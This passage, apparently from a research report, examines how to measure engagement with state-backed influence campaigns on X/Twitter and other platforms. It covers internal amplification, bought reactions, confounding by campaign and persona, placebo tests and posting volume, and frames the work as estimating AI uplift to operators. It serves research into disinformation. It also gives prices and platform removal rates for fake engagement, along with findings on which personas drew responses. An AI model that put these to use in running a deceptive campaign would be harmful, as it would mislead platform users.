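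Researchers also need to count likes, reposts, quotes and replies separately. *Carthago Delenda Est* (2024), which models how opinions spread on Twitter, treats likes as positive and replies as moderately negative, since people often reply to disagree. If likes and replies are added together, a post that annoys readers can score as high as one they approve of. An operator may want to annoy readers, but researchers should be able to distinguish annoyance from approval.

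### Removing the campaign's own reactions

For retweets, a researcher can subtract internal amplification, because the files contain the campaign accounts' own retweets:

external retweets = recorded retweets − retweets by accounts in the dataset

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of an account's retweets that comes from a coordinated group. Some accounts relied heavily on such groups, while others, such as the commentator Jackson Hinkle's, also had many retweets from a broader audience. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* reports that accounts inside the campaigns contributed only 0.10 to 5.31 per cent of the reach of the most successful posts in seven state campaigns.

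Likes are harder to trace because the files do not name the accounts behind them. But an account can like a post only once, which limits how many likes a campaign's own accounts could have supplied. MENA2's 16 accounts could have given its 24,579 tweets at most 393,264 likes, or 29 per cent of the total, so at least 71 per cent came from other accounts. This method is much less useful for APAC3, whose 1,872 accounts could all have liked the same tweet.

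The limit covers only the accounts in the files, and X explains in its description of the archive that accounts that never posted, such as those used only to like other posts, may be missing. Twitter's *New disclosures to our archive of state backed information operations* describes a Saudi network of more than 88,000 accounts. The company released only the core accounts and a random sample of the rest, partly to protect people whose accounts the operators might have taken over. Because the sample is random, researchers can use it to estimate the full amount of amplification if they know what share of accounts it contains. If it contains one in ten of the amplifying accounts, for example, they can multiply its retweets by ten.

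People outside a campaign can also engage with its posts out of courtesy. The "Follow Back Resistance" in MENA2's name was a real community of left-leaning Twitter users who promised to follow one another and regularly retweeted posts with the group's hashtags. Real Americans may well have liked @AliciaSmith987's posts, but some may have been supporting a fellow member rather than responding to a particular post. A content effect estimated from this account might not apply to accounts outside the community.

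### Bought engagement

An operator can also buy reactions. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, tested how easy this is. Between September and November 2025, the researchers created 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts, and bought engagement from ten commercial sellers. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from 30,011 fake accounts.

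The researchers put the cost at €252, or about a quarter of a cent per reaction. The unit cost is approximate because they give the same total for a separate test with advertisements. A basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers cost the most on X and the least on Bluesky, although views alone were cheap on X, where €10 bought 156,000. A ready-made fake account cost about one euro cent on Instagram or X and about 72 cents on VKontakte, the Russian social network.

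Sellers delivered about 76.5 per cent of the order within 72 hours, down from 96 per cent in 2024. They were fastest on TikTok and Instagram and slowest on VKontakte. The researchers then checked how much the platforms had removed.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement remaining after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
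| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |

The publication gives both figures for TikTok without explaining the difference. The results for VKontakte and Bluesky matter most for counting engagement, because deleting an account there often left its reactions in place. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts, but 70 per cent of the fake engagement remained. Researchers therefore can't assume that either platform's counts are free of fake engagement once the bots are suspended.

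The advertising test measured paid distribution and paid reactions separately. The team spent €130 on advertisements run from purchased accounts and got 206,234 views but only 200 likes, about one per 1,000 views. It then spent €121 on fake comments for the same posts and got 17,442 of them. After 72 hours, Instagram posts had 340 per cent of the comments ordered, X posts about 25 per cent, YouTube posts 21 per cent, Facebook posts less than 1 per cent and TikTok posts none. Ranking these advertisements by total comments would therefore measure how well each platform kept out the seller's fake comments.

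The researchers also bought equal amounts of engagement for AI-generated and manually created posts. Delivery was faster for the AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, and for the manual ones on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The accounts that engaged were fake, so these differences are not evidence of which kind of post real audiences prefer.

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sources, counted 274 million views on X for 34 false claims about France and Germany that Storm-1516 had spread since January 2025. At the NATO researchers' price, that many fake views would cost about €17,600. There is no evidence that Storm-1516 bought views, and its stories clearly reach real users, but we can't tell from a view count alone how many of the views were real.

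Takedown datasets don't mark bought reactions either. Researchers can sometimes check whether the accounts that retweeted or replied also react to unrelated products or cryptocurrency scams, but they usually can't do this for likes. The most practical precaution is to repeat the analysis with replies or quotes from identifiable accounts and see whether the result holds.

### Counts as a snapshot

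The engagement totals in a takedown dataset are recorded at one moment, usually near the removal of the accounts, so posts from the last few days had less time to collect reactions than older ones. In the study of radical-right influencers, original posts typically received 99 per cent of their engagement within a week, so leaving out each account's final week should remove most of the problem. Those influencers had at least 5,000 followers, and posts from small accounts may follow a different pattern, but excluding a week discards little data.

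Reactions that have disappeared are harder to correct for. When a platform suspends an account, the likes and retweets that account gave may drop out of other accounts' totals. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* (Pierri et al., 2022) reports that interactions involving older accounts that Twitter suspended declined during the study, probably because Twitter suspended them while the researchers were collecting data. Two people who downloaded the same posts a month apart could therefore get different counts.

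The missing accounts may have been influential. *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?* (2020) ranked 9.9 million Twitter users by their influence on how tweets spread. Four of the top 1,000 were known troll accounts, and Twitter had since suspended 22 per cent of the regular accounts in the top 1,000. Some of the suspended accounts may have belonged to undetected campaigns, and others to real people who broke the rules. Losing the campaign accounts' reactions makes the count of external engagement more accurate, but losing real people's reactions makes it too low.

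Suspensions can also cause researchers to subtract the campaign's own retweets twice. If Twitter recorded the totals after suspending some of the campaign's accounts, the totals may already exclude those accounts' retweets, and subtracting them again would underestimate engagement from outside the campaign. One check is to look for posts with fewer recorded retweets than the listed accounts alone made, which would be impossible if the totals were complete.

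### Modelling zeros and rare hits

After cleaning, most posts still have no engagement and a few have thousands. An ordinary regression on such data mostly fits the hits. Researchers often use a negative binomial model instead, which is designed for counts and allows their variance to grow faster than their mean:

ln *μ* = *a* + *bx* + *u*

variance = *μ* + *kμ*²

Here *μ* is the expected engagement for a post, *x* is a feature such as an expression of fear, *u* adjusts for the account that published the post, and *k* measures the extra spread. Because the model uses logarithms, e^*b* is the ratio of expected engagement for posts with the feature to expected engagement for posts without it. *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) used a model of this type. Its coefficient for the effect of fear on likes was −0.069, and e^−0.069 is 0.933,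 so videos that expressed fear had 6.7 per cent fewer likes.

It can also help to model the zeros separately, using another identity:

mean engagement = share of posts with any response × mean among posts with a response

For the midterm likes, multiplying 0.16 by at least 16.3 gives the same mean of at least 2.6. A feature might help a post get its first like without making it more likely to get many likes, or the reverse, and a single average would not show the difference.

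The adjustment for accounts matters because posts from one account share the same followers. MENA2 has 24,579 tweets but only 16 accounts, and much of its success came from one account, @AliciaSmith987. Treating the tweets as independent observations would make any result look far more certain than it is. One solution is to draw repeated random samples of whole accounts, instead of individual posts, and see how much the estimate changes. If it falls sharply whenever @AliciaSmith987 is left out, it reflects that account rather than the campaign as a whole.

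Differences between campaigns can have an even larger effect. Shafin and Ahmed compared raw averages across their whole pool, originals and retweets together. Toxic posts averaged 20.63 engagements and other posts 3.46, a ratio of about six. But Russian posts, which had far more engagement of every kind, made up 21 per cent of the toxic posts and only 6 per cent of the rest. Among Russian posts, the averages were 86.08 and 27.88, a ratio of about three. For everyone else, the published figures imply averages of roughly 3.7 and 2.0, a ratio of less than two. The pooled ratio is larger than the ratio in either group because it also includes the difference between Russian campaigns and the others. Their significance test, with a *t*-value of 94, shows that the pooled averages differ by more than chance would explain, but it does not correct for this difference between campaigns.

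### What breaks comparisons between platforms

The 10Votes network shows that the same operator can do much better on one platform than on another. Its main Twitter account posed as a progressive advocacy group and had 2,244 followers. A linked TikTok account had 122 followers and a few hundred views per video. A Reddit account, apparently run by the same operator, often posted identical content. It became a moderator of a political forum and collected more than 150,000 points of "karma", Reddit's running total of other users' votes. DiResta and colleagues also found a candidate for county office in Texas sharing the group's endorsement on Facebook, which no Twitter count would include. Someone with only the Twitter data would have underestimated the operation, because its best audience was on Reddit.

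But karma and likes are different measures, so they can't be used to calculate how many times better the operator did on Reddit. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (2021), a study of suspected troll accounts on Reddit, used each comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes). The suspected trolls averaged 5.7 and other accounts 4.8. A comment with 500 upvotes and 500 downvotes would score zero, the same as one that everyone ignored, whereas a Twitter post that provoked 1,000 people would probably have many replies. Instagram and YouTube publicly show likes and comments but nothing equivalent to a retweet count. Twitter has also changed which counts it shows, partly hiding quote counts in 2020 and later, as X, adding public counts of views and bookmarks.

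Views are especially hard to compare. A view of a text post may mean only that the post appeared on someone's screen, while a video normally has to start playing to count as viewed. Neither shows whether the person paid attention. Researchers with access to platform data on exposure for the 2020 US election found that deceptive networks had reached at least 37 million users on Facebook and 3 million on Instagram, though the same company owns both (*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, 2026).

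Resharing affects how far a post can spread beyond an account's followers. On Twitter, one retweet from a popular account could immediately put a post in front of a new audience. On platforms where people find most posts through recommendations, the ranking system does more to spread posts beyond followers, and follower counts are a poorer measure of the potential audience. The system may also show a post to more people if it gets early engagement, so that a small difference in appeal grows into a large difference in likes. The size of an effect then depends on the strength of that feedback as well as on the post.

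Platforms also change their ranking rules. According to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, Meta stopped limiting political content in users' feeds in January 2025 and went back to personalising it. Identical political posts on Facebook in 2024 and 2025 would have been ranked under different rules, and a researcher might mistake the resulting change in engagement for an improvement in the campaign.

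X differs in similar ways from the Twitter of the public archive. Most of the archive's accounts operated when a blue check mark meant that Twitter had confirmed the identity of a notable person or organisation. X now sells the mark and gives subscribers' replies a better position, so an operator can buy some prominence without buying fake likes. A variable called "verified" therefore measures different things in old and new data. Moderation has also changed, with mixed results. In the NATO tests, the share of fake engagement still on X after four weeks fell from 83 per cent in 2021 to 43 per cent in 2025, but when the researchers reported a sample of the surviving accounts, X removed only 2.5 per cent of them.

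Even on one platform, the size of an effect can depend on which kind of engagement is counted. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026) studied YouTube videos in South Korea and the United States. In South Korea, videos with strong moral condemnation had about 4 per cent more views, 16 per cent more likes and 73 per cent more comments than videos without it. A researcher who had only the view counts would conclude that moral condemnation has little effect on engagement.

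The direction of an effect is more likely than its size to carry over from one platform to another. Moral condemnation was also associated with more engagement in the American videos, and negative sentiment with more likes, comments, shares and views in the German TikTok study. These features are related but not identical, and neither study covered covert campaigns, but the agreement across platforms and countries makes it reasonable to expect a similar direction elsewhere. That expectation still needs to be tested on the takedown data. On Korean YouTube, sympathy for people who are suffering went with more views but fewer likes and comments, so the direction may also depend on the measure of engagement. The 73 per cent increase in comments is even less likely to apply elsewhere, and gives no basis for predicting how many more retweets a Russian account would have received on Twitter in 2017.

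## Testing whether content predicts engagement

To find out which content audiences responded to, researchers usually score each post in a takedown dataset for features such as anger or insults, then use a regression to estimate how engagement changes with each score. They normally include the number of followers as well, because an account with a large following gets more reactions whatever it posts. The simplest version is

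ln *y* = *a* + *b* × feature + *c* × ln *F* + error

where *y* is a post's engagement and *F* is the account's follower count. If posts from accounts with equal followings were alike in every other way, *b* would be the content effect. They rarely are. Two accounts with 5,000 followers each may have attracted completely different people, and one may have posted during an election while the other posted two years earlier.

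### Moral, emotional and partisan language

*Framing Influence* (Feehan, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, applies this method to 3,101,744 English tweets that Russia-linked accounts published between 2009 and 2018. It tests whether moral language is associated with more retweets than emotional or partisan language.

The moral categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgements rest on a few basic concerns. A classifier called Mformer scored each tweet from 0 to 1 for five of these: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Feehan measured emotion with a program that looks up words in a dictionary linking them to emotions such as fear, anger and joy, and partisanship by counting matches with 96 keywords, such as "republican" and "take a knee". The outcome was log₂(retweets + 1), where adding one avoids taking the logarithm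 of zero.

The main models leave out tweets in which the dictionary found no emotion, so they cover 1,765,496 of the 3.1 million tweets. Feehan added the groups of variables in steps and recorded R², the share of the outcome's variation that a model explains.

| Variables in the model | R² |
|---|---|
| Followers | 9.5% |
| Followers and emotion | 9.8% |
| Followers and moral language | 11.2% |
| Followers, emotion and moral language | 11.6% |
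| All of these and the number of partisan words | 11.9% |

Adding all the content variables to follower count explains a further 2.4 percentage points of the variation in engagement, and most of that comes from moral language. With all 3.1 million tweets, the full model explains 11.4 per cent of the variation.

In the model with followers and moral language, fairness has a coefficient of about 0.35. Because the outcome is a base-2 logarithm, the predicted value of retweets plus one is 2^0.35, or about 1.27, times as high at a fairness score of 1 as at a score of 0. A tweet predicted to have 99 retweets at a score of 0 would be predicted to have about 126 at a score of 1, and one predicted to have none would be predicted to have 0.27. Most of these tweets are much closer to having no retweets than to having 99.

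A move from 0 to 1 in the fairness score is also larger than the usual difference between two tweets. The average score was 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the score is one standard deviation higher, the number of retweets plus one is about 7 per cent higher, compared with 30 per cent for a difference of one standard deviation in followers.

The results for individual partisan keywords are much less reliable. "Parkland shooting" has the largest coefficient for retweets, 4.27, which would multiply the number of retweets plus one by about 19. But its standard error implies that only about 20 of the 1.77 million tweets contained the phrase, and "march for our lives", which has the second-largest coefficient, appeared in about two. In a separate model of likes, "red pill" has a coefficient of −39.5, which effectively predicts no likes. Feehan suggests that such terms may suffer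 from overuse or backlash. A simpler explanation is that only a few dozen tweets contained the phrase and none of them happened to get a like.

### Which moral language did best

Feehan's abstract lists authority and care as the types of moral language most strongly associated with higher engagement, while the chapter on engagement lists fairness, loyalty and care. The full results in the annex support the chapter's findings on fairness and loyalty, and authority has the smallest coefficient of the five types. The table below combines the annex's correlations with its coefficients from the model of followers and moral language. The last column is calculated from those coefficients and the published standard deviations.

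| Variable | Rank correlation with retweets | Coefficient | Change in retweets + 1 for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.070 | 0.35 | +7% |
| Loyalty | 0.022 | 0.32 | +4% |
| Sanctity | −0.020 | 0.24 | +3% |
| Care | 0.077 | 0.21 | +5% |
| Authority | 0.074 | 0.18 | +3% |
| Followers (log₂) | 0.403 | 0.12 | +30% |

Care and authority do have the highest correlations with retweets before any adjustment for followers, which may be where the abstract's claim comes from. But accounts with more followers used more authority language, so part of that correlation reflects audience size. Smaller accounts used more sanctity language, so its correlation with retweets is slightly negative, but its coefficient is positive once the model takes followers into account. Fairness has the largest coefficient and the largest effect per standard deviation. The order of the other four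 depends on the measure, so a propagandist could not learn much from it.

Anger's association with retweets also changes sign, from a slightly positive rank correlation (0.046) to a coefficient of −0.38 in the model with emotion and followers. Feehan finds this surprising because earlier research associated anger with wider sharing, and suggests that the moral scores may already capture morally justified anger, leaving only a less appealing kind. But the coefficient was already negative before the model included moral scores, and adding them only moved it from −0.38 to −0.43. The adjustment for followers is a more likely reason for the change, because larger accounts used angrier language.

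### Why a low R² does not make content unimportant

It is tempting to conclude from an increase of 2.4 percentage points that content hardly matters. But R² depends on how common a feature is as well as on how much difference it makes. For a feature that a tweet either has or lacks,

share of variation explained = *p*(1 − *p*)*b*² / variance of the outcome

where *p* is the fraction of tweets that have it, assuming that it is unrelated to the other variables. The variance of Feehan's outcome is 1.57. Suppose that some kind of post doubles retweets plus one, so that *b* is 1. If 1 per cent of tweets are of that kind, the feature explains 0.6 per cent of the variation. If half of them are, it explains 16 per cent. The effect on each post is the same in both cases, and an operator who could produce more such posts would want to know about it even if R² had barely moved.

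Feehan's variables also cover only a small part of what a reader sees. They leave out whether a tweet is funny, whether its claim is new and what the attached picture shows. Some of the remaining variation in engagement is due to luck, such as whether someone with a popular account happened to see the tweet, which no description of the content could predict.

The 9.5 per cent for followers is also an unreliable measure of how much the audience matters, because Twitter's files contain only one follower count per account, from around the time of its suspension. An account that ended with 50,000 followers may have had 200 when it posted its first tweets, but the regression uses 50,000 for all of them. This error weakens the apparent effect of followers. It can also make content look more important than it was if an account changed its subject or tone as it grew.

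Feehan's dissertation concludes that likes depend more on account size than retweets do, but the rank correlations don't support this, since followers correlate with likes at 0.389 and with retweets at 0.403. The model of likes seems to fit far better, with a pseudo-R² of 0.865 for followers alone, but that figure can't be compared with the 9.5 per cent. A pseudo-R² compares how probable the data are under two models and is not a share of variation.

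The choice of model strongly affects the estimates. In the fullest models, when loyalty goes from 0 to 1, the number of retweets plus one is 1.20 times as high, while the number of likes is 3.6 times as high. Part of this difference may be real. But the retweet model uses logarithms, which reduce the influence of very popular tweets, while the like model estimates the mean, which a few such tweets can dominate. Likes averaged 13 per tweet, with a standard deviation of 606. Estimating uplift requires the mean, so the like model is more useful here, but its result is also more likely to reflect one or two successful accounts.

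Neither model adjusts for which account wrote a tweet, and the standard errors for retweets treat 1.77 million tweets as independent observations. The data probably also include retweets, because Feehan began with 3.1 million English tweets, while other research on the Internet Research Agency implies that its accounts wrote only about 2.1 million original tweets in English. If so, other people wrote some of the language that Feehan scored and earned any retweets it received.

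### Toxicity and the difference between campaigns

In the toxicity study by Shafin and Ahmed, part of the sixfold gap in engagement between toxic and other posts came from differences between campaigns. The last row of this table shows how much, based on a recalculation from the paper's post counts, not a published result.

| Posts | Toxic: number | Toxic: mean engagement | Other: number | Other: mean engagement | Ratio |
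|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 859,285 | 20.63 | 55,499,962 | 3.46 | 6.0 |
| Russia | 176,645 | 86.08 | 3,166,049 | 27.88 | 3.1 |
| All except Russia | 682,640 | 3.69 | 52,333,913 | 1.98 | 1.9 |

Total engagement for each group of posts is the number of posts multiplied by their mean engagement. Toxic posts received 17.73 million engagements, of which 15.21 million, or 86 per cent, went to Russian posts. The remaining 2.52 million went to 682,640 non-Russian posts, an average of 3.69 each. Non-toxic posts received 192.03 million engagements, including 88.27 million for Russian posts. That leaves 103.76 million for 52.3 million non-Russian posts, an average of 1.98 each.

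If Russian accounts had written 5.7 per cent of the toxic posts, as they did of the others, instead of 21 per cent, the mean for toxic posts would have been

0.057 × 86.08 + 0.943 × 3.69 = 8.4

and the ratio would have been 2.4 instead of 6.0. Statisticians call this problem confounding: a third factor, here the campaign, is related both to the feature and to the outcome. A bigger sample doesn't help, since the mix of countries would be just as uneven with ten times as many posts.

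A ratio of 2.4 still does not establish a content effect, because the toxic posts within Russia may have come mostly from accounts with more followers. Shafin and Ahmed found that accounts with at least one toxic post averaged 2.72 engagements per post and the others 1.67, which suggests that the accounts differed as well as the posts. The pattern also varied by country. In Indonesia, toxic posts averaged 3.45 engagements and other posts 0.29, but in Honduras, Saudi Arabia and Catalonia, toxic posts averaged fewer engagements than other posts.

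"Toxic" also covers several kinds of content. Shafin and Ahmed counted a post as toxic if Google's Perspective API scored it above 0.5 on any of six measures. About half of the toxic posts contained insults and 40 per cent contained profanity, but only 13 per cent attacked people for their identity. *Manufactured Divisiveness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows why this matters when comparing campaigns. Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, used a language model to find hostile posts in seven campaigns from Twitter's archive, then sorted 5,457 of them by target. About 50 per cent attacked groups of people such as Muslims or immigrants, 30 per cent attacked parties or politicians, and 20 per cent attacked foreign states.

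The kind of hostility differed sharply between campaigns. Attacks on groups of people made up 68 and 61 per cent of the hostile posts in the two Russian campaigns. In the two Iranian campaigns most of the hostility was directed at states, and in the larger Venezuelan one 94 per cent was partisan. A single hostility score would therefore group Russian posts about Muslims with Venezuelan posts about politicians. If toxic Russian posts got unusually high engagement, the reason could be the group they attacked rather than their tone. Ferrara did not measure engagement, and the categories are uncertain. Two experts who sorted 80 difficult posts had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the differences between campaigns are too large for such disagreements to explain.

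### The identity an account claimed

Engagement with the Internet Research Agency's accounts varied more with the identity an account claimed than Feehan found it did with moral language. *Black trolls matter* (Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues, 2022) used the unredacted version of Twitter's data on the agency, which included account names. Earlier researchers had sorted the accounts into types such as "right troll" and "left troll". Three coders read the name, profile and five random tweets of each of the 218 left-wing accounts and classified 107 as posing as Black Americans, with at least two coders agreeing on each.

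The researchers removed retweets, which left 5.2 million original tweets. Even among these, 85 per cent had no likes and 80 per cent had no retweets. But 75 per cent of the tweets from accounts that posed as Black activists had at least one like, and 73 per cent had at least one retweet. No other type of account got either kind of response on more than half of its tweets.

Conservative personas still had the most total engagement, with 25.0 million likes, retweets and replies compared with 22.7 million for Black personas and 4.6 million for other left-wing ones, but only because they tweeted more. Black personas published a little over a third as many tweets as conservative ones and averaged roughly two and a half times as much engagement per tweet.

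Freelon and colleagues used negative binomial models to test whether followers or other features explained the difference. Their controls included followers, account age, tweet length, links and images. Because the models would not run on the full data, they drew 500 tweets from each of nine account types, estimated the model, and repeated this 1,000 times. Posing as a Black activist was the strongest predictor of engagement. For retweets, the gap between Black and other left-wing personas was 2.3 times as large as the gap between right-wing and left-wing ones. For replies it was 3.3 times as large, and for likes the two gaps were about the same size.

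The study also shows how a broad category can hide the feature that matters. Much of the apparent difference in how people responded to left-wing and right-wing messages came from 107 accounts with Black personas. Separating these from the other left-wing accounts reduced the gap between left and right by 65 per cent for retweets, 42 per cent for likes and 70 per cent for replies.

Reactions from the agency's own accounts do not explain the result. Those accounts supplied 2.9 per cent of the retweets that the agency's tweets received and 1.3 per cent of the replies. For the Black, left-wing and right-wing personas, they supplied well under 1 per cent of either. The exception was the "fearmonger" accounts, which spread false news stories and got nearly three-quarters of their retweets from the agency's own accounts. These figures do not rule out reactions that were bought or came from undetected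 accounts.

The main weakness is the small number of accounts. Drawing 1,000 samples of tweets shows that the result does not depend on which tweets the researchers picked, but every sample came from the same 107 Black personas. A few very successful personas could produce the whole difference. Resampling accounts instead of tweets would test this.

These findings also suggest another explanation for Feehan's results. Black activist personas presumably wrote a lot about racial injustice, which a classifier might well score as fairness. The keyword "blm" (Black Lives Matter) appeared in roughly 3,300 of Feehan's tweets and was associated with a count of retweets plus one about 2.3 times as high. Readers may have responded to those words or to the kind of account that used them, and a regression that doesn't include persona can't separate the two effects.

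### Is a persona content or audience?

A persona looks like content because the operator writes it. Its name, picture and profile appear beside every tweet and change how people read the tweet. For example, a complaint about the police means something different coming from a supposed Black activist than from a supposed conservative.

But a persona also affects who sees the posts. *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum* describes how the Russian operators used racial and political identities to get into distinct groups of real users. For *Talking to Trolls*, Linvill, Warren and Moore (2021) collected about 210,000 replies, quotes and other mentions of the agency's accounts from the month around the 2016 election. They read 5,000 of these and could classify 4,489. Only about 14 per cent of those attacked the account or its views. Most were supportive,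 especially towards accounts with a clear ideology, so the people who responded had mostly come across an account they agreed with.

Linvill and colleagues also found that accounts got more engagement on days when the mentions were more supportive. This fits the idea that agreement helps posts spread, but a popular post may also attract more supporters. One account, @TEN_GOP, which posed as an unofficial account of the Tennessee Republican Party, received about 62 per cent of all mentions.

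Freelon and colleagues adjusted for how many followers an account had, but not for who those followers were. Followers of Black activist accounts may have retweeted more than other people, regardless of what they read. The researchers also caution that their data do not show whether the people who engaged were Black.

Measuring a content effect requires holding the account and its audience constant. A persona is part of the account, so the difference that Freelon and colleagues measured is not a content effect. Personas still matter to AI's uplift, because a language model might help an operator maintain a convincing identity for months. An estimate of that uplift should therefore include the persona's effect but calculate it separately, to avoid attributing it to the wording of individual posts and then counting it again as audience size.

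One way to do this is to study repurposed accounts. When an operator gives an existing account a new name and identity, most of its followers stay for a while, so a sudden change in engagement would be evidence of the persona's effect. The subject of the tweets usually changes on the same day, so researchers would have to compare tweets on topics that the account covered both before and after. They could also look at reactions from people who found the tweets through a hashtag and had not chosen to follow the account.

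### Whether sounding American helped

Language models are especially good at fluent prose, so it matters whether audiences ignored Russian tweets because they sounded foreign. In *Do I sound American?*, Suk, Lukito and colleagues (2022) compared the grammar of the Internet Research Agency's tweets from 2016 and 2017 with that of American tweets and found systematic differences. They then examined how the Russian tweets' syntax, topic and sentiment were related to retweets.

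Both steps are necessary. A difference in grammar doesn't show that it put anyone off, and some of the differences may have nothing to do with a writer's English. For example, the agency ran accounts that imitated local news feeds, and headlines leave out words that people use in conversation. If those accounts also got few retweets, headline grammar would appear to reduce engagement even if no reader minded it. Suk and colleagues controlled for topic and sentiment, which helps, but syntax can still reflect the type of account.

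Feehan tested the resemblance to American tweets differently, by training a classifier on the words used by US politicians, politically engaged users and random users. It classified about 67 per cent of American tweets correctly. It placed 49 per cent of the Russian tweets with engaged users, 46 per cent with random users and 5 per cent with politicians. The operators' vocabulary was evidently closer to that of ordinary users than to that of politicians. But the classifier had to choose one of three American groups, so the result doesn't show that an American reader would have thought an American wrote the tweets. Showing people the same message in native and slightly foreign English would provide better evidence, and AI-written posts make that experiment easy to run.

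### Placebo tests

In a regression on millions of tweets, almost any feature will be a statistically significant predictor of engagement. In Feehan's fullest model, a fairness coefficient of only 0.0065 would have been significant, equivalent to a difference of less than half a per cent in retweets plus one. The actual coefficient was 0.33, so chance alone can't explain it. But significance doesn't rule out other explanations, such as that certain accounts used the feature or that it was common in a busy month.

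A placebo test adds a feature that should have no effect on readers, such as the number of times the letter k appears in a tweet. If that feature predicts engagement about as well as moral language does, the apparent effect of moral language probably comes from something else, such as the tweet's length or the account that wrote it. A related method is to shuffle the moral scores among tweets that one account published in the same month and rerun the regression. Shuffling preserves the differences between accounts and months but breaks the connection between a tweet's words and its own retweets. After 1,000 shuffles, the researcher can see whether the real scores predict retweets better than the shuffled ones.

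*Five Myths About Influence Operations*, Ferrara's June 2026 preprint, applied a placebo test to moral language. It covers the same seven campaigns as *Manufactured Divisiveness*: two each from Russia, Iran and Venezuela, and a small one from Bangladesh. For five of them, Ferrara also had a matched set of ordinary users. Ferrara specified the tests in advance and corrected for their number, because about five in every hundred tests can be expected to give "significant" results by chance.

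Ferrara tested moral contagion, the idea that posts with moral and emotional words spread further. Earlier research had found this effect among ordinary users, and many people assumed that state campaigns succeeded by exploiting it. The finding did not replicate in any of the seven campaigns, and a meaningless placebo feature predicted engagement as well as moral and emotional words did.

This is hard to reconcile with Feehan's conclusion that moral framing is the most consistent predictor of engagement. The two studies even share much of their data, since one of Ferrara's seven campaigns is the Internet Research Agency's. But they measured slightly different things, because moral contagion concerns words that are both moral and emotional, while Feehan's classifier scored tweets for moral concerns and treated emotion separately. A tweet can appeal to fairness in a neutral tone, so the fairness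 result could hold even if moral contagion does not.

The more important difference is what each study used as a comparison. Feehan tested whether including moral language improves predictions of retweets, and whether it predicts them better than emotional or partisan words do. Ferrara tested whether it predicts them better than something meaningless does. Only Ferrara's comparison can show that an association isn't specific to morality. Feehan's coefficients still fairly describe which tweets had more retweets, but until someone tests them in a similar way, there is little reason to believe that adding fairness language to a tweet would raise its retweets by 27 per cent.

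Ferrara's result does not prove that moral language has no effect. A placebo can predict engagement because, for instance, it tracks the length of a tweet and longer tweets contain more information. Moral language might still have a real but modest effect that this kind of data can't separate from such influences. The result also covers only seven campaigns, all of which Twitter caught. Ferrara repeated the study's tests of coordination, changes in language and the separation of topics among accounts on twelve further groups of campaigns, but not its test of moral contagion.

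### Scripts rather than learning

*Five Myths* also examines whether the operators learned from their audiences, which should have led them to publish more of whatever had recently done well. Ferrara found that they mostly followed scripts. Apparent responses to feedback were rare and faded back towards the campaign's usual behaviour, as random fluctuations do.

The study's protocol also included a placebo test for this question, based on future reception. Operators cannot react to likes they have not yet received. If next week's likes predict today's topics as well as last week's do, the operators are probably not reacting to likes, and both the topics and the likes may be following something else, such as an election.

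If an operator kept repeating successful themes, those themes would become associated with growing accounts, and a regression could make that association look like an effect of the themes. Scripted posting removes this problem, although scripts can still assign different themes to different accounts.

It also means past campaigns are a poor guide to what a campaign could achieve by testing its content. Ferrara warns that an operator who used language models to optimise against feedback would look measurably different from these seven, but presents this as a possibility, not a finding.

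The Internet Research Agency's choice of personas is consistent with scripted work. Freelon and colleagues point out that its best-performing types of account were among its least prolific, and ask whether it learned from its own results. An operator who wanted only engagement would seem to have had good reason to shift effort from conservative personas to Black ones. But the agency may have wanted to reach conservatives for other reasons. The Black personas may also have already reached most of the people who would respond to them, in which case further tweets would have done less well than the earlier ones.

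## Testing whether posting volume or audience explains reach

Further posts add little once an account has reached most of the people who would respond to it. An operator who publishes more might show extra posts to the same followers, get more chances at one post that spreads widely, or crowd out what other people are saying, and the return on extra posts is different in each case.

### Repetition, chances and crowding out

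Posting more to the same followers increases views faster than it increases the number of people reached. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* describes a network in Kosovo that posted links to a website full of advertisements. Its accounts directly reached 467,164 US Facebook users, who saw its content an average of 36 times each. Reshares by other users reached 9.4 million people, who saw it about twice each. The direct audience was 5 per cent of the people reached but accounted for nearly half of the views.

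A campaign can also treat each post as a lottery ticket. If every post has a probability *p* of spreading widely, and the posts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *N* posts succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If one post in 100,000 succeeds, 100,000 posts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 200,000 give an 86 per cent chance. The expected number of successes doubles, from one to two. An operator who wants as many successes as possible therefore gains more from the extra posts than one who needs only one. For a small campaign, the difference between these goals hardly matters, because going from 1,000 posts to 2,000 raises both the chance of at least one success and the expected number of successes from about 0.01 to 0.02.

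Posts probably don't succeed independently of each other, because posts from one account share its followers, identity and risk of suspension. Suppose each account has a 1 in 100 chance of finding an audience that spreads its posts. Each post from an account that finds one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and posts from other accounts never succeed. The average post still has a 1 in 100,000 chance, but 100 accounts with 1,000 posts each have a 47 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 63 per cent if posts were independent. In this example, doubling the number of accounts helps more than doubling the posts per account, raising the chance to 72 per cent rather than 58 per cent.

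Copied text creates the same problem, since posting a thousand versions of a story that interests nobody is closer to making one attempt than a thousand. A post's odds of success can also change during a campaign. A successful post may bring in followers who make the next success more likely, and heavy posting may lead the platform to demote the accounts.

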